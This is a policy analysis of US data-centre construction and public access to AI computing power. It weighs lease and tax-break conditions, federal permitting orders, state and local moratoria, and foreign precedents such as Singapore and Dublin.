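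The argument is weaker if the capacity has to be free. In 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that it made them set aside, which was 47% in one year. The Court rejected the government's argument that growers who disliked the rule could sell their grapes for another use. A court might treat computing time differently because it is a service, while raisins are physical goods. No court appears to have ruled on a requirement to set aside computing capacity, so a county that imposed one would have to pay to defend it in a test case.

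### Public land

A government can set lease terms on its own land that a zoning board can't impose on private land, because a developer has a right to make reasonable use of its own property but no right to lease someone else's. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* cites the clause in the Constitution that gives Congress full authority over federal land.

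President Biden tried this in Executive Order 14141, six days before he left office in January 2025. The order told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites and lease them for frontier AI data centres. Companies would pay market rent and the full cost of power and grid equipment. They would aim to start building by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

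Its compute-sharing term was weak. As the text in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) shows, companies had to "develop plans to make available computational resources" to start-ups and small firms on nondiscriminatory terms. The term had several gaps:

- It set no minimum share and covered only compute that the company wasn't using for frontier training or had not promised elsewhere, so a company that used everything for training would owe nothing.
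- It required a plan, and didn't say what would happen if the company failed to carry it out.
- It was for commercial use by small firms, which left out universities, hospitals and charities.
- It promised equal treatment and no discount, so a start-up would still have paid the going rate.

In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order*, Biden (2025) said that some of the new capacity would be "committed for use by small businesses and startups". This went further than the order, under which a lease could have included such a commitment but didn't have to.

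Other parts of the order might have done more for access. The departments were to choose at least one bid from a group of small or medium-sized organisations, if a qualified group applied, which would have let smaller firms own a frontier data centre instead of renting spare capacity. Where appropriate, companies would have had to give the government access to models from these sites for national security, at market rates or better. The departments also had to count payments in kind when working out the cost of a lease. That might have allowed a company to pay some of its rent in computing time, although the order doesn't mention this.

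President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with a new one that also offers data centres federal loans, grants and tax incentives (Federal Register, 2025). When the Energy Department named its first four sites the next day, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, it had not yet asked developers to bid for them, so the compute-sharing term was never tested there. The law firm Pillsbury describes the new policy as a way to speed up permits for projects that need more than 100 MW, and mentions no duty to share compute.

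The new order does include one tool that could secure some capacity for public-interest users, the "offtake agreement", in which a buyer commits in advance to take part of a project's output. Governments usually use these agreements for energy or materials, but an agency could sign one for chip-hours. This would help a smaller developer borrow money, because lenders prefer projects with a guaranteed customer.

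Federal laboratories already have partnerships with companies to share computing power. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced two AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, with the chipmaker AMD and other companies. A department official told Reuters that the government would host the machines, the companies would supply the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The department has a similar partnership with Nvidia and Oracle for the Equinox and Solstice supercomputers. The public announcements didn't give the percentage each side would receive, so it's impossible to tell whether the government got enough in return for its land and electricity. The department could pass its share on through INCITE, a programme that already lets outside researchers apply for time on its supercomputers.

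The AI Now Institute would go much further than requiring companies to share capacity. If Congress won't ban data centres on federal land, the institute wants public research institutions to own and run all those built there. The centres would serve public research, including AI research that doesn't depend on ever-larger models, and would do no work for the defence industry, immigration enforcement or fossil-fuel extraction. Their owners would also make payments equal to the local taxes they avoid. Companies couldn't evade a set-aside, because they would hold none of the capacity. But Congress would have to fund the centres. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $8.5 billion a year. At that rate, even a 100 MW site would cost over 100 times the annual budget of NAIRR's new operations centre.

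### Tax breaks and contracts

A tax break works like a lease, because the company can refuse the condition by paying its normal taxes. That protects the rule in court but also limits how much a government can ask for. If a tax break saves the owner of the 100 MW site $30 million a year but the duty costs $59 million, the owner will refuse. A government would have to reduce the reserved share, let users pay the running cost, or accept interruptible service.

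The tax break also has to be one the company can't get elsewhere on easier terms. States compete for data centres, and a developer with offers from two states will probably choose the one that doesn't ask for chips. A condition on a federal tax break would avoid this problem. The obvious candidate is bonus depreciation, the early write-off that Senator Warner's disclosure bill would tie to a green-building standard.

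A separate Warner bill would suspend the tax break for equipment in AI data centres for five years and put the money into a fund for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, according to his office's *A Framework for America's AI Future*. This would work much like a fee on AI data centres. Congress could pay for public compute the same way, though researchers would then compete with displaced workers for the money.

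Another bill in Warner's package, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act (AI AGENT Act), would guarantee AI agents secure access to certain large online platforms, but it would not give anyone a right to chips or to a model. The aim is to let a start-up's agent book travel or shop for its user as easily as a big company's. The Federal Trade Commission would keep a register of trusted agents.

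A contract is the simplest legal route. A city can buy computing time, or a developer can promise some in a community benefits agreement, and courts generally hold companies to what they sign. But if the city says or strongly hints that the permit depends on the promise, a developer that refuses to sign and is denied the permit could challenge the denial under *Koontz*. The city's legal risk is lower if it offers something extra in return for the computing time, such as cheaper land, and would approve the project on ordinary terms without the deal.

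### What happened when hospitals owed free care

The United States has tried for decades to get public service from private buildings it helped pay for. Under the Hill-Burton Act of 1946, the federal government gave hospitals money for construction. In return, the hospitals promised a "reasonable volume" of free or cheap care to people who couldn't pay, unless the hospitals couldn't afford it.

For about 25 years the government neither said how much free care was reasonable nor checked whether hospitals provided it, and many provided little. Patients rarely knew that hospitals had this duty, so few asked for free care. Some hospitals counted ordinary unpaid bills as charity after failing to collect them.

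Enforcement began in 1970, when a federal court in Louisiana allowed poor people to sue hospitals that had taken the federal aid. In 1972 the government issued rules that spelled out what hospitals had to do for 20 years. Each year, a hospital could provide free care worth 3% of its operating costs or 10% of the federal aid it had received, or it could certify that it turned nobody away for lack of money. This "open door" option was easy to abuse, because a hospital that didn't advertise free care had few people to turn away.

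In 1979 the government removed that choice and tightened the rules in other ways. Hospitals had to post notices, tell patients individually about free care and decide in writing who qualified. They could no longer count bad debts as charity, and they had to make up any shortfall in later years, even if that extended the duty beyond 20 years. The hospitals' trade association sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1983.

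The term in Executive Order 14141 resembles the hospitals' promise before 1972, in that neither sets an amount or gives users a way to complain. Brazil's law does set a number. The United States could use the Hill-Burton formula to set one that grows with the subsidy. Under the 1979 rules, the yearly amount was the lower of 3% of yearly costs and 10% of the aid received. For the 100 MW site, 3% of yearly costs would be about $22 million. If the owner had received a $200 million tax break, 10% of the aid would be $20 million. The lower amount, $20 million a year, would pay for about 2.7% of the site's compute at the owner's cost.

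Notices would matter for compute as well, because a small college won't apply for computing time it doesn't know is available. An owner should get credit only for hours that an approved user received, not for idle machines or customers who didn't pay. The make-up rule needs one change, because an hour on an ageing chip loses value quickly, while free surgery is worth about as much to a patient next year as this year. An owner that falls short should make up the same market value in computing time on its current hardware.

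## Would faster building without conditions widen access?

Faster building would probably widen access a little, mainly by lowering prices and loosening usage limits for people who use models that other companies run. It would do less for universities and small firms that want their own chips, because large AI developers reserve so much of the new capacity in advance. The US federal government has limited power to speed up construction, since states, localities and utilities make most of the decisions that delay data centres.

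### The case for speed

AI companies ration their services because they have too few chips to serve all their customers. If they had more, they would compete by cutting prices or raising usage limits, and no committee would have to decide who deserved access. Conditions on new data centres can delay that supply when each study, hearing or negotiation postpones a site's opening.

Short delays matter because capacity is growing an estimated 3.4-fold a year. If every new data centre in the world opened *d* months late, capacity at any moment would be 3.4^(−*d*/12) times what it would have been without the delay. The effect on prices depends on elasticity, which measures how strongly users respond to price. With an elasticity of 1, a 1% lower price leads to about 1% more use.

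| Delay to all new capacity | Capacity | Price if elasticity is 1 | Price if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% lower | 11% higher | 5% higher |
| 3 months | 26% lower | 36% higher | 17% higher |
| 6 months | 46% lower | 84% higher | 36% higher |

This is the best case for building fast, and it overstates the effect of most conditions. If only a tenth of new sites faced the six-month delay, capacity would be less than 5% lower. Developers who know that approval takes three months longer can also apply three months earlier. The elasticities are illustrative too. Chip rents rose when capacity ran short in early 2026, but we can't tell from that how far a given amount of new capacity would lower them.

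Supporters of fast building can also argue that it is fairer. Deposits and lengthy studies are hardest on small builders, so removing them might let more companies compete with the hyperscalers.

### What the federal government has done

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on 23 July 2025. The text, in the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, defines a data-centre project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI. A project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four tests:

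- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 MW of electricity demand;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

The $500 million test makes no difference to data centres, because the definition already excludes any that need 100 MW or less. It matters for the other projects the order covers, such as power lines, gas turbines and chip factories. A university computing centre the size of Horizon's, at 15 to 20 MW, is far too small to count as a data-centre project.

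The order offers qualifying projects several kinds of help:

1. **Money.** The Commerce Department is to start an initiative that could include loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives.
2. **Lighter environmental review.** The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study the effects of a major project before they approve or fund it. Agencies must look for "categorical exclusions", which exempt whole types of action from detailed study. They must also presume that federal aid worth less than half a project's cost does not trigger NEPA. The government could therefore lend $4.9 billion towards a $10 billion data centre, and the loan alone would normally require no review.
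3. **Easier pollution and wetland permits.** The Environmental Protection Agency is to change its rules to speed up permits, and the Army is to consider a standard permit for building in wetlands.
4. **Land.** The Interior, Energy and Defense Departments are to offer sites. By spring 2026 the Energy Department had identified 16, according to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026), and wanted the ones it selected to be running by the end of 2027.
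5. **A managed timetable.** Projects can join FAST-41, a 2015 programme named after a section of a transport law. Agencies agree on a joint schedule for their reviews and publish their progress, but every legal requirement still applies.

The Permitting Council (2026), which runs FAST-41, announced that the programme's first data centre joined on 2 April 2026. The project would expand a campus near Richmond, Virginia, that belongs to QTS, a data-centre company owned by the investment firm Blackstone. In mid-2026 the Federal Permitting Dashboard's *QTS Richmond Technology Park Data Center 5 (RIC5)* (2026) listed four reviews, none complete, with the last expected to finish in June 2027. QTS expects to start construction by January 2028, two and a half years after the executive order.

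The head of the Permitting Council says that reviewing a power plant, a transmission line and a data centre in parallel saves 25% of the time per project, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process*. That would shorten a 14-month review by about three and a half months, which would be valuable to a builder. However, the figure is the agency's own, and the Richmond expansion has no power plant to coordinate.

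Congress has since gone further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026. The act limits lawsuits over permits, limits the length and scope of reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act, and expands federal power to approve large transmission lines (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, called the act a major boost to the AI boom.

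But the new law does set conditions, directing federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Edwards (2026) reports in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the law's sponsors, said this could bring in about $55 billion for transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under existing policy. The full $55 billion averages $5.5 billion a year, less than 1% of what the hyperscalers were on course to invest in 2026. Congress put faster approvals and higher charges for data centres in the same law, so the two aims don't always conflict.

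### Can Washington override a county?

Most data centres are on private land, so developers need state and local permission whatever federal agencies do. Executive Order 14318 does not change zoning, state permits or utility rules, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Many states also run environmental reviews on their own schedules. Faster federal reviews would not have changed St. Joseph County's vote against the second campus near New Carlisle.

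The December law will make it harder for states to challenge projects over water quality or to delay certain interstate transmission lines, according to Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*. But governors and legislatures will still have many other ways to block a data centre.

Housing advocates solved a similar problem by going to state governments, which overrode local limits on new homes. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that this is unlikely to work for data centres, because states have joined localities in restricting them. State politics have changed quickly. Bernard's *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) reports that bills to create or increase incentives made up about 32% of the data-centre bills in a 2025 review but 11% of those in the 2026 sessions.

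The remaining option is a federal override. In December 2025 Trump told the Commerce Department to publish a list of state AI laws it considered invalid, but MultiState reported at least three months later that no list had appeared. Overcash (2026) argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoria. Congress would have a stronger legal basis. Reason points out that Congress overrode some local zoning in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which stopped localities from using their rules to keep out mobile-phone service. The same act created the fund that gives schools and libraries cheaper internet access, so it is a precedent for combining easier building with a duty to widen access.

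Republicans are divided over an override. In June 2026 Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania proposed a bill to protect municipalities from lawsuits by developers whose data centres they turn down. It would also make community benefits agreements a condition of federal tax incentives, according to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026).

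### When speed backfires

A local approval can matter much more than a federal one, as QTS found. Two days before its Richmond expansion joined the federal FAST-41 programme, a Virginia appeals court ruled against the Digital Gateway, a much larger development that QTS and another company planned in Prince William County. The county board had approved the 2,100-acre project, but a judge cancelled the rezoning in August 2025. The judge found that the county had given inadequate public notice, reviewed the project too lightly and unlawfully waived important studies, according to w.media's *QTS walks away from 2,100-acre Digital Gateway project in Northern Virgina*. The county gave up its defence in April, and QTS abandoned the project that summer.

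Sightline Climate's *Paperwork kills the biggest planned data center corridor* concludes that the shortcuts that got the Digital Gateway approved also caused it to fail. Opponents might have found another reason to sue even if the county had done everything properly. But a few more months of study and a correct newspaper notice would have cost the developers far less than losing the site.

The same problem could follow the December law. Opponents told Liu and colleagues that the law would not stop them, and according to the article it could even intensify the backlash. A lawyer fighting the gas plants planned for Meta's data centre in Louisiana said the case relied heavily on state law. Newly elected governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pausing or restricting data centres. Opposition was already growing because of electricity bills and water use, so it's hard to say how much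 federal haste has added to it.

Some developers have responded by slowing down and offering more. Amazon has stopped asking officials to sign non-disclosure agreements about its projects. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, told Liu and colleagues that he expects developers to make larger concessions, such as paved roads, a new school or improvements to a hospital. If he is right, developers may have to negotiate conditions even in places that impose none formally.

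### What holds up a data centre?

A data centre needs an approved site, power and chips, and the scarcest of these determines how much capacity can open. In the illustrative example below, doubling the number of approved sites increases that capacity by only 11%, because chips become the limit.

| What is available in a year | Now | With twice as many approved sites |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sites | 9 GW | 18 GW |
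| Power plants and grid connections | 12 GW | 12 GW |
| Chips and memory | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| **Capacity that can open** | **9 GW** | **10 GW** |

The evidence on which limit applies today is incomplete. The clearest figures are for local opposition, which blocked or delayed at least 106 data centres in the first half of 2026, according to the monitoring group Data Center Watch (cited by Liu and colleagues). The planned investment in these projects was about $198 billion, equal to about a quarter of the hyperscalers' expected capital spending for 2026, so local approval is a real constraint.

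But the comparison exaggerates the loss of computing power. Developers would have spent the $198 billion over several years, some projects are only delayed, and a company that loses one site can often build at another. The count also doesn't show how long those projects would have waited for equipment even if nobody had opposed them.

Many would probably have waited anyway, because chips, memory and gas turbines are all in short supply. A project with a permit may still lack a transformer, which changes the voltage of incoming power, or an electrician to install it. Grid connections are another persistent cause of delay, and MultiState notes that the executive order largely doesn't cover them.

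Faster permitting could eventually ease equipment shortages, because the executive order also covers factories that make chips, turbines and transformers. Suppliers may also be more willing to expand if they trust that their customers' sites will open. These effects would take years, though, and in the meantime faster approval of data centres would mostly leave developers waiting for chips instead of permits.

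### Who gets the new capacity?

Suppose an AI developer rents 20,000 chips on short contracts, then signs a long contract for a new site with 100,000 more. Other customers can get the 20,000 chips only if the developer gives them up when the site opens. In a shortage, it will probably keep them. Anthropic already had several long contracts when it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in a single quarter.

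The developer's own customers would benefit more. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, and at that ratio 50,000 of the new chips would serve users. This substantial benefit could reach a hospital or a charity as easily as a bank. But a research group that needs to run its own software would have to wait until the big developers stopped outbidding it.

The largest project in FAST-41 may help today's users less. The planned 10-gigawatt campus at a former Energy Department site in Pike County, Ohio, will be a "frontier training" data centre, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). Training there could produce better models, and the owners could later use the chips for inference. But although the project uses public land, the announcement contains no commitment to give anyone a share of the computing power.

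### Is this really building without conditions?

Critics can fairly object that federal policy is a subsidy and doesn't leave the matter to the market, because a government that lends money, leases land and overrides local rules has chosen which projects to help. In the earlier example of a company borrowing $10 billion for chips over five years, a federal guarantee that cut its interest rate from 12% to 6% would save it about $400 million a year, more than the $332 million minimum electricity bill for a 1,000 MW site in Indiana.

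The 100 MW threshold directs this help to the biggest builders. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that past laws and policies helped concentrate control of AI in a few Silicon Valley firms. Cheap federal loans for 100 MW sites could do the same, even if the government treated every applicant equally.

Supporters can reply that a subsidy is justified if it produces computing power the country needs, and that the December law makes data centres pay for the grid. Both points may be right, but they make it harder to argue that asking for public access in return would distort a free market. Such a condition would also be legally safest in a loan or a lease.

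### If the boom ends in a crash

Building as fast as possible could also produce more data centres than anyone will pay for. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, warns that a railway-style bust could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first (Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*). Railway history gives the comparison some support. After the financial panic of 1873, American railways consolidated until seven groups controlled two-thirds of the track, according to Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

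Optimists reply that investors lose money in a crash but everyone else inherits what they built. Railway tracks laid in the 1880s were still useful in the 1920s, and much of the optical fibre laid in the 1990s still carries internet traffic. Railways charged by weight and distance, so most of the gain from reaching new markets stayed with the farmers who used them. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, similarly expects that a crash could leave cheap assets, although utilities and infrastructure funds would be the likely buyers.

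Kshirsagar thinks AI will be different for two reasons. AI chips become obsolete in one to three years, so a newcomer who buys them after a crash can't compete with firms that run the latest ones. The hyperscalers also sell AI services themselves. They can see which of their customers' products are succeeding and launch rival versions, whereas railway companies knew much less about the farms they served and rarely tried to run one.

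The claim about obsolescence is too strong for many users. In October 2026 customers were still paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, about four years after Nvidia introduced it. The shortage has kept that price up, but universities would benefit if it fell in a crash. An owner that has already paid for a chip is better off renting it out at any price above its running cost than leaving it idle. Electricity for a Blackwell chip costs only about 18 cents an hour at the power price in Epoch AI's model. A research programme with $7 million a year can rent about 84 B200s at the late-November price, but could rent about 1,600 at 50 cents an hour.

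A glut would therefore help researchers and public agencies more than start-ups hoping to challenge the leading developers. The benefit might not last, because independent cloud companies with large debts would be among the first to fail. If hyperscalers bought them, small customers would have fewer providers to rent from when demand recovered.

The buildings and their grid connections would be the most durable assets, as they can outlast several generations of chips. A public institution could bid for them too, if it had the money ready when they came up for sale. NAIRR's new operations centre could not do this, because its award doesn't allow it to buy research computers.

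## What would a pause on construction do to access?

A short local pause would barely change who can use advanced AI. A long national halt would probably narrow access, because the companies that already control chips would keep them while demand continued to grow. None of the main American pauses would give public-interest users a share of the compute while construction is stopped or as a condition for restarting it.

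### What a pause is for

People who call for a pause want different things from it, and a pause that achieves one aim can fail at another.

| Aim | Example | What would end the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write rules | New York's halt to state permits | The state finishes an environmental study |
| Leverage for national law | The AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and data centres |
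| Slower AI development | Limits on training that AI developers would agree to | Developers get better at understanding and monitoring their models |

A county can pause construction while it writes a noise rule and leave existing data centres alone, but slowing AI down would also require restricting existing data centres, because their chips can go on training new models.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

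Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the national bill in 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York followed on 24 June with a House version that had nine co-sponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers a data centre that draws more than 20 MW and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. Those two features are typical of AI sites, so the test would exempt many older data centres that host websites and company records. But small builders could still be covered below 20 MW, because the bill also applies to a site of any size that develops or runs AI models "at scale", and it doesn't define scale.

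The data centre for Horizon, the public supercomputer in Texas, has a capacity of 15 to 20 MW, so it would pass the power test but could easily count as running AI at scale. The bill has no exemption for universities, hospitals or government laboratories.

From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building or "upgrading" an AI data centre. Amazon would have to stop work on the remaining buildings at New Carlisle, leaving the campus with less than half the computing power planned for early 2028. The bill doesn't define "upgrading". If the word covers replacing old chips with new ones, owners of existing data centres couldn't add computing power that way. If it doesn't, they could, but nobody without an existing data centre would have that option.

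The halt has no end date. Congress would have to pass one or more laws that expressly end it and that ensure all of the following:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release;
- workers benefit from the economic gains of AI, with policies to prevent job losses and share the wealth;
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
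- affected communities can approve or reject each project;
- data centres receive no government subsidy and create union jobs.

None of these conditions concerns who may use the compute. The condition on sharing wealth comes closest, but a tax on AI companies would satisfy it without giving universities any computing time.

The ban on subsidies could make public access harder to secure. A tax break or cheap public land is the safest legal basis for asking a company to reserve capacity, and the ban would rule out both. If read strictly, it might also stop a state from paying for a university's computing centre. The condition on bills is hard to meet because a data centre can pay its full share of grid costs and still raise the price everyone else pays for scarce generation.

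The Energy Secretary would publish a quarterly report on AI data centres' water and energy use, pollution, wages and financing. The listed topics do not include the number of chips or the customers who rent them.

The bill also bans exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The ban would begin immediately, before the United States had passed such laws itself. Few if any countries review every AI product before release, so the ban would reach allies as well as China. British and European public computing programmes could lose their supply of American chips. Without the ban, though, American companies could build the same data centres abroad.

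### New York's order

New York's pause is much narrower. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on 14 July 2026 that stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits to data centres able to use 50 MW or more. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the pause lasts until another state agency finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

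The order doesn't affect projects whose applications were complete by 14 July, or projects that need only local approval. The more than 130 data centres already operating in the state can continue. The order is meant to give officials time to write guidelines that protect residents and the environment, according to CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*.

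Unlike the national bill, the order exempts data centres used mainly for medical care, education or specified research. A university could therefore build a large computing centre while Amazon waited, but one that rents from a commercial cloud would gain nothing from the exemption.

Hochul also told the state's development agency to write a guide within 60 days for localities that negotiate community benefits agreements. Foley & Lardner list infrastructure, child care and direct payments as examples of benefits it would cover. The guide could also include computing time, which local officials might not otherwise think to request.

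The legislature wants stricter rules, and on 4 June it passed a bill that would halt permits for one year (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). The bill applies to data centres of 20 MW or more and would create separate electricity and water rates for large ones. It had not yet reached the governor on 2 December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*), so a developer planning a 30 MW site can't yet know whether it will need to wait.

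### Bans at the ballot box

The council of Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, went further than a pause and banned data centres by ordinance. In March 2026, it put the ban to voters through *Resolution No. 2026-R6* (City of Monterey Park, 2026). In June, 86% voted for the ban in the count reported by the magazine Governing. Only another public vote can overturn it.

The developer whose plan started the dispute had already withdrawn. The project would have needed about 50 MW and brought the city about $5 million a year in tax, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Filled with Blackwell chips, a site that size would have had almost six times the AI computing power of Horizon. The developer may find another city, so this computing power wasn't necessarily lost.

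On 3 November, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on the ballot in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney (2026) reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters sided against data centres and that citizens, rather than officials, had started more than half of the measures.

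Mahoney describes the successful measures as bans or halts, but Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which tracked them, also counted caps on megawatts, referendums on the zoning of single sites, and advisory questions. An advisory vote puts pressure on a council but doesn't stop construction.

Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters were worried about energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI. The places that voted are mostly small, and the larger consequence may come through state politics. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship the same day, had called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The legislature meets in January anyway, so she may not need the moratorium.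 A halt in Texas would affect far more computing power than the one in New York.

### Who gains when supply stops growing

The effect on prices depends mostly on where else the chips can be installed. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the sample covered only 10 to 20% of the world total. The table combines them with the estimated 3.4-fold yearly growth in capacity, assuming that without a pause capacity would grow at the same rate everywhere.

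| One-year halt to all construction and upgrades | World capacity after a year (today = 1) | Compared with no halt | Price compared with no halt, if elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 3.4 | | |
| United States stops, and all its new chips go abroad | 3.4 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| United States stops, and growth elsewhere is unchanged | 1.6 | 53% lower | 2.1 times as high |
| United States stops and its export ban leaves only China growing | 1.36 | 60% lower | 2.5 times as high |

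Other countries couldn't find power and buildings for all the American chips within a year, so without an export ban the result would fall between the second and third rows. The moratorium bill is closest to the last row because it stops work already under way and blocks exports.

New York's order would barely change the figures in this table. Few projects without a complete permit application in July 2026 could have opened within a year even without the order, and their developers can send the chips to another state.

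A national halt would be a windfall for anyone who already holds capacity. If rental prices doubled from October's level, the chips at New Carlisle could bring in another $19.6 billion a year without Amazon installing any more. A tenant with a fixed rent would get the gain instead. Anthropic might not keep that gain at Colossus, because SpaceX could end the agreements early and ask for more.

Users with fixed budgets would lose some access. If prices doubled, a research programme could rent only half as many chips. Public machines such as Horizon would remain free for researchers, so a pause would strengthen the case for having some publicly owned compute before it began.

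The largest developers could still expand by outbidding everyone else. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and that its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI found that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's compute. If they use 45% of a fixed supply, they can double their share only by taking 45 of the 55 percentage points that everyone else uses. Universities, small AI companies and providers of open-weight models share that 55% with the owners of recommender systems, who could well afford to keep their chips.

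Fast construction can also concentrate computing power in a few companies, because the leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the total. Nobody knows whether a pause or fast construction would lead to concentration sooner. But in a growing market, a small user can at least keep the chips it has.

People who use AI through a subscription would feel a halt more gradually. Providers can reduce the computing power their models need, which would offset some of the shortage. If usage still grew faster than efficiency, providers would have to tighten usage limits or raise prices.

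### Singapore and Dublin

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when land and electricity were running short. It ended the halt in January 2022 and held a competition that July for 60 MW of capacity, which drew more than 20 proposals. A year later the government chose four, from Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance, and raised the total to about 80 MW.

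The pause gave Singapore the bargaining power to demand very efficient buildings and compare what each bidder would do for the economy. The published criteria did not require bidders to set aside a share for public-interest users, though the method would have allowed it. All four winning bids came from large companies, as one would expect from a contest that rewards expensive engineering and international connections.

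Meanwhile, much of the demand moved across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor, which had almost no large data centres in 2021 but well over 1,000 MW of capacity by 2024, counting planned and unfinished sites. Data-centre space in Singapore became very scarce. In 2023 the property firm CBRE put the vacancy rate below 2% and rents among the highest in the world. The pause explains only part of the scarcity and high rents, because Singapore is short of land and was already expensive.

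Ireland reached a similar result without a formal ban. In late 2021 its energy regulator told grid operators to judge each new data centre by its location and whether it could supply its own power. EirGrid, which runs the transmission system, then indicated that the Dublin grid would have no capacity for new ones until about 2028. In December 2025 the regulator replaced this unofficial halt with published terms. A new data centre must provide generation or storage to match its demand, on site or nearby, and meet 80% of its yearly use with additional Irish renewable power.

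Ireland's existing data centres kept growing during the halt because companies that already had grid contracts could keep filling their buildings. Data centres used 14% of the country's metered electricity in 2021 and 22% in 2024. The halt kept out new companies, so only incumbents could expand.

Both pauses lasted about three or four years, much longer than the one year New York expects. Each covered one small market, with other places nearby where companies could build. They are decent evidence about how a pause affects local rents and existing owners, but weak evidence about a nationwide halt in the country that has most of the world's AI chips.

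### Does a pause create bargaining power?

Supporters argue that a government can set conditions on a data centre only while it can refuse the project, and that a pause restores the power to refuse where developers have been building without case-by-case approval. A pause also lets neighbouring towns agree on terms instead of competing to offer the biggest tax break.

Developers would probably give up a lot to avoid waiting. In the earlier example, a 100 MW site renting its chips at $3 an hour would earn about $434 million a year after costs, and a 5% set-aside would cost it $59 million a year. Losing one year's profit would therefore cost as much as honouring the set-aside for more than seven years. The loss would be smaller if the delay only postponed the profit, but the developer would still have room to make concessions.

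Whether anyone can use that power depends on how the pause ends. Singapore had approvals to hand out, so bidders competed for them. Under the national bill, a developer can't earn an exemption by offering a university computing time, because only Congress can lift the pause. The industry would have a strong reason to lobby for new laws, but might find it cheaper to lobby for repeal.

New York's pause is a better fit because it has a likely end and the state is already writing guidance on what communities should ask for. But an American state has less freedom than Singapore, whose government controls most of the land. If a state required developers to provide free compute before it approved data centres on private land, it would face the same constitutional tests as a county that put the requirement in a permit.

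Supporters can also say that people who have little access today would lose nothing from a pause and might not gain much from faster building. That is a fair point about people who have never used a cloud cluster, but it is less persuasive for a start-up or research group whose rental contract runs out during the pause.

### The objection about China

Senator Mark Warner, who wants data centres to disclose their water and power use, opposes a moratorium because he thinks China would move ahead while the United States stood still. The strength of this objection depends heavily on how long the pause lasts.

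According to Epoch AI's 2025 shares, the United States had about five times as much computing power as China. If American capacity stopped growing and China's tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, China would catch up in about 18 months (3^*t* = 5, with *t* in years). China probably can't grow that fast while American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. If its capacity only doubled each year, catching up would take about 28 months. A one-year pause would therefore leave the United States with a smaller lead, but a halt with no end date could eliminate it.

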